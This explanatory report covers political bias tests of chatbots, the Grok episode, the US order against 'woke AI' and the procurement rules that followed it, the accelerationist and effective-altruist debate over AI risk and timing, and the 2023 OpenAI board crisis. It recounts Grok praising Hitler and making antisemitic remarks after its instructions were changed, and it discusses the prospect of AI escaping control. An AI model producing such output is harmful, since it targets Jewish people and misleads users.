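| One topic from five angles | OpenAI | 4 models, about 500 prompts | Low bias, except on charged prompts |

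Readers noticed the same lean in answers that weren't forced, so the objection to forced choice doesn't undermine the finding about its direction. But the objection does undermine the precise questionnaire scores and any rankings based on small differences between them. Paired prompts can't settle the direction, because a high score for even-handedness means only that a model helps both sides about equally. A model could do that and still favour one party when pressed for its opinion.

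### What happened when xAI steered Grok the other way

Musk had promised that Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, would be an alternative to "woke" AI, but readers in the Westwood study thought xAI's models leaned left too. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, instructing it to treat the media's viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. On July 8, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames.

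xAI deleted the posts and apologised. It blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, including one not to worry about offending politically correct people and another to match the tone of the post it was answering. Extremists wrote to Grok, and it replied in kind. xAI released Grok 4 the following day, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering a contested question. The company changed the instructions again.

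xAI attributed much of the problem to an instruction to match other people's tone, so these failures don't prove that a right-leaning chatbot will express Nazi views. As with Gemini, someone seems to have written a short, general instruction without foreseeing when it would produce something grotesque. By November 2025, Grok 4 was scoring 96% in Anthropic's test.

Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed strong, opposing partisan preferences when pressed. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked both models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of the 67 heavily Republican districts.

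The test forces a choice, so Röttger's objection applies. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But wording alone is unlikely to explain opposite preferences this strong. Web search may explain part of Grok's result. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared among its search results in 39% of answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%.

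### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, fifteen days after Grok's posts about Hitler, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order gives three examples of ideological AI, all left-wing, and does not mention Grok. One example evidently refers to Gemini's pictures. In the others, a model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

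The order restricts which language models federal agencies may buy and places no duties on companies that sell nothing to the government. It states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and science, and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

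The order's neutrality rule is narrower than its title suggests. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. An unintended slant from the training text doesn't clearly break this rule, and neither does a deliberate slant that the developer discloses. Under the order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

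The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had 120 days to write guidance and took three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, but exempts AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

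Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, often called a card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more information when the planned use seems to justify it, as with a chatbot that serves the public. This can include system prompts, content filters, results of tests with paired political prompts, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies are supposed to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

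### How agencies applied it in 2026

The Department of Energy adopted a demanding contract clause in May. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the department's instructions to its contracting staff, includes a model clause requiring that an AI system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Unlike the president's order, which concerns developers' intentions, the clause concerns results, so a contractor could break it by accident. Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct any problem at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. The department has left out its contracts with the outside organisations that run its laboratories because it has not worked out how to apply the rules to research.

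The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government uses, wrote several drafts of its rules for AI contractors. Both the March and June drafts required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft also barred contractors from intentionally adding partisan judgements through their choice of training data, system prompts or other settings. The June draft therefore also covered firms that only configure someone else's model.

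Those firms objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that an association of contractors told the agency its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, whose chief executive has called on Silicon Valley to serve the country, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, saying it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control.

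The final clause took effect on October 19, although formal rulemaking is still to come (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and may now suspend a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on the two principles four days after the clause took effect (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

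No agency seems to have publicly cancelled a contract over ideological bias. Officials called Anthropic "woke" in 2026, but their dispute with the company was about the terms of military use.

### Neutral tools or pressure on speech?

One argument for the order is that people can switch chatbots if they dislike one's politics, but they can't switch tax offices or benefits systems. If those agencies use AI to answer questions or draft decisions, a partisan slant would affect people who never chose the product. Governments also set standards for everything else they buy, and tests have found a political lean in most leading models. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed parts of the GSA's drafts, accepts that agencies should check for bias. Its legal director, Corynne McSherry, called bias a significant problem in various models (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

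McSherry finds the term "unsolicited ideological content" vague, and fears it could become a code for excluding companies whose answers officials dislike. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government contracts at George Washington University, greeted the GSA's retreat with "Hallelujah". She thinks the original requirement was unworkable technically and contractually. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* makes a more basic criticism, that researchers can't precisely define political bias because nobody has a precise definition of neutrality.

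The order's two principles can also conflict. It counts "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make AI ideological. But if an official asks an AI model whether past discrimination in mortgage lending still affects Black families' wealth, a truthful answer has to discuss evidence that many scholars would describe as systemic racism. In its 2025 summary, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation called the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

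Some experimental evidence suggests a similar conflict. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues used standard collections of true and false statements to train models to score statements for truthfulness. The models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements. The cause is unclear, and the collections may themselves have been slanted. But a vendor that trained hard for the first principle might unintentionally fall short of the second.

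The free-speech objection is that the government might use its purchasing power to influence what everyone else reads. The First Amendment lets the government choose what to buy, but limits its control over what contractors say outside the contract. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt an official position on prostitution as a condition of funding. The order covers how a model is "developed", and most developers train one model for all their customers, so a condition on training would also affect the version the public uses. A vendor could limit the problem by giving agencies a separate system prompt.

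The government may be able to influence vendors without cancelling any contracts. Under the GSA's June draft, officials could test a model without revealing the questions or the methods. A vendor that doesn't know the test, and could lose access at any time, has reason to keep its model from giving any answer that might annoy the administration. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thinks the final clause still leaves some room for such political use, but less than the draft did.

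Other critics think the rules are too weak. Hickok (2026) argues that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Both complaints can be true, since a rule can be too vague to keep out biased models and still frighten companies that want to keep their contracts.

Disclosure avoids much of this difficulty, because an agency can require a vendor to show its system prompt without defining neutrality. An official who read an instruction to diversify every picture of a person might well have asked how it would affect pictures of Vikings. But OMB left system prompts off the list of documents that every vendor must supply. Even publication might not have prevented Grok's failure, since xAI was already posting Grok's system prompts online in July 2025 and said that the harmful instructions had returned by mistake.

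## What do accelerationists and effective altruists disagree about?

Accelerationists and effective altruists disagree about how much harm delaying AI would do, and about whether markets or governments are more likely to keep it safe. Both expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that both sides thought AI would determine civilisation's fate, while a separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both views as "AI hype". The dispute over delay depends heavily on whether people who don't exist yet should count. Changing that assumption can change, by a factor of nearly eight million, how much risk is worth taking to get advanced AI a year sooner.

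### Verdon's argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, runs the AI hardware company Extropic. He announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement defined itself against effective altruism from the start. In a 2023 online discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalled that he and the other founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

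The movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. In this theory, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives it off as heat. Verdon and bayeslord, a pseudonymous co-founder, conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy. Living things do this well because they copy themselves, and intelligent ones do it better because they can work out where to find more energy. Companies and states compete for resources in much the same way, so Verdon and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too. They describe speeding up this whole process as following the "will of the universe".

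Verdon and bayeslord draw on biology to argue against regulation. According to Fisher's theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. They argue that regulators reduce variety in the economy and so make it slower to adapt. They add that officials never have enough information to steer something so complex, and that a hierarchy fails if the people at the top become corrupt. The same reasoning supports open models, because many independent groups can experiment with them and no single authority can control the technology.

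Verdon and bayeslord also say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and expect intelligence to move to other materials in order to spread beyond Earth. They see no need to worry that unconscious machines will replace conscious beings, because they think such "zombie" intelligences would lose the evolutionary competition.

Critics reply that none of this shows that acceleration is good. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, calls the argument a naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what people should do from what nature does. The contributor says accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because it always wins. But if acceleration were inevitable, nobody would need a movement to promote it. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat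 a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

The physics also gives no way to tell good futures from terrible ones. An AI that killed everyone and covered the planet with power stations would capture far more energy than humanity does. Fisher's theorem has a similar limit, because "fitness" in biology means success at reproducing, so a virus that spreads faster is fitter. As for the zombies, nobody has shown that consciousness helps anything compete.

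Verdon doesn't seem to rely on physics alone. According to a defender in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is an ordinary moral belief that most effective altruists would probably accept. The same defender says the real disagreement is over whether markets will make AI behave well without anyone directing them. The claim that they will doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and Andreessen argues for it more fully.

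### Andreessen's case for growth

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He concludes that lasting growth must come from technology, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks markets direct technology best because the people closest to a problem know most about it, and a central planner can't collect what they know. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while everyone else gets the rest.

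Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, applies the phrase to regulation, but Andreessen's wording would also cover a voluntary pause.

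The enemies Andreessen lists are ideas rather than people. Besides tech ethics and social responsibility, they include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "risk management", which he presents as names for a six-decade campaign against technology. Existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, is the main reason effective altruists work on AI. Andreessen names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, alongside Adam Smith and Friedrich Nietzsche.

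His best historical example is nuclear power. He argues that excessive caution stopped the West from building reactors that could have supplied almost unlimited clean energy, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Many people worried about AI would agree with him about reactors, but they could still object to the comparison because survivors of a reactor accident can learn from it and build a safer reactor, while extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

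Andreessen's murder argument is incomplete because he counts only the lives AI would save. If AI might also kill people, he should count those deaths too, and he estimates neither number. Nordhaus's figure also weakens Andreessen's case, because a company that receives only 2% of the benefit of its technology may bear an equally small share of the harm, and then the market gives it too little reason to be careful. Customers can stop buying a bad product, but that comes too late if the product has already killed them.

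### Why a small chance of extinction matters so much

The effective altruist case begins with expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome is multiplied by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. By this measure, a policy that removed that chance would be worth as much as one certain to save 8.2 million people.

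The numbers become much larger if future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the classic calculation in *Astronomical Waste*. In a cautious version, he assumes that each of the ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, and estimates that humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

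Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", even though he admits that this looks like an overwhelming argument for acceleration. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it 10 million years late loses 1% of it. Adding one percentage point to the chance of extinction also loses 1% of it, on average. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, and no AI law would delay anything by more than a few decades.

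The calculation assumes that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today, that those lives would be worth living, and that value adds up without limit. It also makes the large assumption that humanity would last a billion years after surviving the present danger. If other disasters gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction every century, its expected future would be about 10,000 years, and reducing the present risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 100 years. That would still allow a long pause, if the pause reduced the risk by that much.

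### How much risk is one year worth?

The answer changes if only people now alive count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, since many people might die of old age before the benefits arrived.

About 63 million people died in 2025, or 7.67 in every 1,000, according to UN figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*. If advanced AI immediately ended all deaths, getting it a year sooner would save about 0.77% of the people alive. An added extinction risk of 0.77 percentage points would kill the same number on average, so a one-year speed-up could justify at most that much extra risk.

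| Whose lives count | Share lost through a one-year delay | Most added risk worth taking to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if AI would prevent all deaths | 0.77% | 0.77 percentage points |
| People alive now, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.077% | 0.077 points |
| Everyone over the next 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| Everyone over the next billion years | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001 points |

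The top row's assumptions favour accelerationists, because new medicines take years to test and distribute, and no medicine prevents every accident or war. The sum also counts all deaths equally. This is reasonable if AI would give everyone centuries of extra life, because the old would then lose about as much by dying as the young. If AI only cured diseases within a normal lifespan, extinction would be much worse per death, because it would kill children as well as people in their eighties.

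Even so, the person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed. In the LessWrong thread *Guys I might be an e/acc*, contributors discussed a pause that would cut the risk of doom from 10% to 5%. At 0.77 points a year, it would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about six and a half years. If it cut the risk only to 9%, it would have to last less than about 16 months. One contributor objected that the original poster's totals for pausing and not pausing were close and the inputs were little better than guesses, so a small change could reverse the answer.

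### Bostrom's later work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines the person-affecting view in detail and reaches conclusions that accelerationists could quote. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

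In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, so people would expect to live longer if AI companies built superintelligence, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If safe superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would fall to about 33%.

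That comparison is with never building superintelligence, which few in the safety camp propose. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. If their work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, then by his formula it is best to launch once the risk is below about 19%, because after that more people would die during another year's delay than the extra safety would save. That means launching immediately if the risk starts at 5%, but waiting about nine years if it starts at 50%.

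The formula overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, so a life expectancy of 40 years becomes a death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are decades away from old age. With a rate of 0.77%, waiting would be worthwhile under the same formula until the risk falls to about 6%. Bostrom's figure becomes more realistic over a delay of several decades, as today's population grows old.

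Bostrom also tests several other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future, or who wouldn't gamble the life they have for a much longer one, should wait longer. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In his most detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until human-level AI exists, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most during that pause, because they could test the real system.

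Unlike e/acc, this advice includes a deliberate pause, though a later one than the 2023 pause letter called for. Some in the safety camp still thought it wasn't cautious enough. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classed the paper as accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view was not his overall position but might be part of a better one.

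In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and was surprised by how easily this could happen. He warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more than humanity as a whole would want, a concern that applies to AI companies.

### Can the risk estimates bear the weight?

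These calculations all need an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone, which nobody can measure. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put it at about one in ten over the next century. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports a 2023 survey of computer scientists in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, although about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. These figures are informed opinions, and they can't be checked against past cases the way an insurer would check the chance of a house fire.

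Accelerationists are right that such numbers can't support precise conclusions. On the person-affecting view, a two-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by two percentage points and a mistake if it cuts it by one, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish the two cases. But the objection applies equally to people who want to go faster, because anyone who says the benefits of speed exceed the dangers has also guessed how large the dangers are, even without giving a number.

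For someone who counts a billion years of future people, almost any reduction in risk would justify a delay, so the exact estimate hardly matters. They need to know whether a policy reduces the risk or increases it. If a badly designed law made extinction even slightly more likely, for instance by driving research into secret military programmes, the same enormous stakes would count against it. Bostrom's 2003 argument therefore gives effective altruists a reason to care about AI risk more than almost anything else, but it doesn't show which laws they should support.

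### Would slowing AI concentrate power or help China?

Accelerationists argue that regulation could itself be dangerous. Enforcing a limit on AI means monitoring who owns large computers and what they do with them. Verdon and bayeslord fear a surveillance state, and Andreessen lists "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" among his enemies. Bostrom shares part of this concern, warning that a pause might require a powerful control apparatus and push the future in a totalitarian direction. If governments exempted national security, AI work could also move from companies to the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups.

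The safety camp can answer that an unregulated race concentrates power too. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and an AI that could do most jobs would give its owners more power than any monopoly has had. Rules also differ greatly in how much authority they create. A worldwide ban on advanced chips would need far more intrusive enforcement than the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 executive order. The accelerationists' argument is therefore much stronger against a global halt than against safety tests for a handful of companies.

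The disagreement over China is also one of degree. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the world might face the same dangers with a less accountable government in charge. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could fail, since the work might move to less cooperative states.

How much a delay would help China depends on how long it lasted and how far ahead American companies were. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be in front. Bostrom calls this "burning" a lead, and considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long without losing its lead.

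A joint pause would avoid the problem if both governments kept to it. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might temporarily suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle, but he warns that either side might cheat or accuse the other of cheating. If the safety camp is right that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, building one first would not protect the winner, and both governments would have a selfish reason to agree to a pause. Accelerationists mostly reject that premise, so the disagreement about China is often the same as the earlier disagreement about risk.

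### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to combine the two positions. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology usually does great harm, but considers AI fundamentally different and thinks it needs unique care. He objects that both sides have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. People in both camps praised the essay, according to 80,000 Hours.

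Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, as long as these don't hand more power to central authorities. Vaccines and secure software are good examples, because they protect people without giving anyone control over them. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that the two aims belong together because free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war that ends with the strongest in charge.

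People can start on the proposal without first settling how likely extinction is, since better vaccines are worth having anyway. It is weaker against the danger that most worries the safety camp, a superintelligent system escaping control. People have usually built defences after a technology did damage, as they did with smog and acid rain, but after such an escape they might not get the chance. Many capabilities are also useful for both defence and attack. An AI that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

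Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on the a16z crypto show, a podcast run by Andreessen's firm (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). They discussed open-source models and whether anyone should slow AI down. The hosts presented the central question as whether people can steer acceleration at all. If Verdon's physics is right, people can't steer it for long, and both Buterin's programme and the safety camp's would fail.

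### One ideology or two?

Some critics think the two camps are too alike for their disagreements to matter much. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place both in a single family of ideas, which they trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that mostly look forward to a humanity transformed by technology. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers should build limited systems they can test for a particular use, instead of pursuing a utopia through all-purpose AI.

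The founding texts support much of the claim about shared ideas. Bostrom's less cautious estimate in 2003 assumes a supercluster filled with simulated minds. Verdon and bayeslord want consciousness to leave biology and spread to the stars. Andreessen thinks Earth could easily support 50 billion people, with many more on other planets. One supporter of e/acc describes it as a continuation of the extropian mailing lists, where enthusiasts discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and space settlement (Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*). A common ancestry would also help explain how Yudkowsky could move from one side to the other. Unchained's columnist similarly calls the two camps branches of one Silicon Valley ideology that leads to authoritarianism.

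But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, and people who share a vision of the distant future can still want opposite laws today. The critique also poorly describes the many effective altruists who work on malaria and poverty.

The two camps don't line up neatly with the parties either. In effective altruism's 2019 community survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, 72% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only about 3% on the right or centre-right. Respondents volunteered, so the survey may not represent the whole movement, but a lead that large is unlikely to be an accident. The result lends some support to the tech right's view of effective altruists as political opponents. It doesn't show that they support progressive workplace culture, and Gebru and Torres attack them from the left. Nobody seems to have surveyed accelerationists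 in the same way. Andreessen writes of techno-optimists, "We are not necessarily left wing, although some of us are", then says the same of the right.

The shared-ideology critique is weakest against people who fear AI for ordinary reasons. If someone cares only about people alive today and thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing them all, that risk amounts to 410 million expected deaths. That person has good reason to want safety rules, even without any view about simulated minds or distant galaxies.

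## How did the OpenAI board crisis change the dispute?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, many investors blamed effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down. Testimony released later suggests that the directors acted mainly because they no longer believed what Altman told them. Safety was part of the disagreement, since some of the statements they distrusted were about safety checks. But this evidence took years to come out, and by then effective altruists had lost much of their influence at OpenAI and much of their support among investors.

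### Money, access and FTX

EA had money and access in the AI industry long before ChatGPT. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Anthropic's first investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk. People linked to EA had therefore helped fund two of the companies building the technology they feared, hoping to make those companies more careful.

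Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought in much more money. He said he had set out to get rich so he could give his fortune away, a plan that effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2022 his FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million, much of it to projects on AI and pandemics, and he and his colleagues invested around $500 million in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt that November after letting his trading firm use customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned and many grants went unpaid. Effective Ventures, the charity group behind several leading EA organisations, later agreed to return almost $27 million.

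The collapse left EA dependent on Moskovitz again. It also damaged the movement's reputation, because EA's leaders had held Bankman-Fried up as a model. Critics argued that people who judge everything by expected value can talk themselves into fraud. EA's leaders condemned what he did, but they had failed to foresee it, even though the movement claims to be good at judging risks.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on November 2, 2023, fifteen days before the board dismissed Altman. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two days before the dismissal, OpenAI's leaders and employees were discussing their worry that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists".

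### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the business. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity" (OpenAI, 2023), and its independent directors held no shares. Formally, they could dismiss a successful chief executive regardless of the cost to investors.

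The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures' British arm. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable ties to EA.

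On Friday, November 17, those three and Sutskever removed Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She tried to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter report.

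Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. They had financial reasons to sign as well as loyalty, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had been trying to save the company from destruction.

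The two sides reached a deal late on November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him.

### Did effective altruists fire Altman over safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, says the decision to dismiss him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown of trust. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to, and that they had moved quickly without a full inquiry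 or giving him a chance to respond.

OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and the summary does not explain what destroyed the trust. The two members of the committee overseeing the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them good reason to want the matter closed.

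Toner gave her own explanation in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she rejected the rumour that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and accused Altman of withholding information from the board and "in some cases outright lying". The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She added that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company, according to remarks reproduced in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a post on an EA forum. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but after years of this all four directors decided they couldn't believe him (Gizmodo).

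Toner had lost her seat and had a reputation to defend, so her account alone would not settle much. Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman of betraying its charitable purpose, and the case produced sworn testimony from people with different interests.

Sutskever's testimony is the most important, because he started the process. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. This makes it unlikely that a sudden discovery or a single argument over safety led to the dismissal.

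The deposition also showed how thin the directors' investigation had been. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check her stories with the other people in them. He blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

Murati herself testified in May 2026. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, but she had still wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart (Bensinger and Babu (2026)). Having wanted him to stay makes her a fairly credible witness against him. *Under Threat of Perjury* reports that she also said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré (2026)). Sutskever's memo covered a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that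 he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed that model.

| Complaint about Altman | Made by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner | Candour |
| Hid his ownership of the Startup Fund | Toner | Candour |
| Told executives conflicting things and set them against each other | Sutskever, Murati | Candour |
| Misinformed the board about safety processes | Toner | Candour about safety |
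| Wrongly said lawyers had let a model skip safety review | Murati | Candour about safety |

None of these complaints is about a product being too dangerous or OpenAI moving too fast. That supports WilmerHale's finding, but the firm separated trust from safety too sharply. A board that exists to keep AI safe depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing, so a director who cares about safety has more reason than most to mind being misled. McCauley linked trust to safety in her testimony, saying she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

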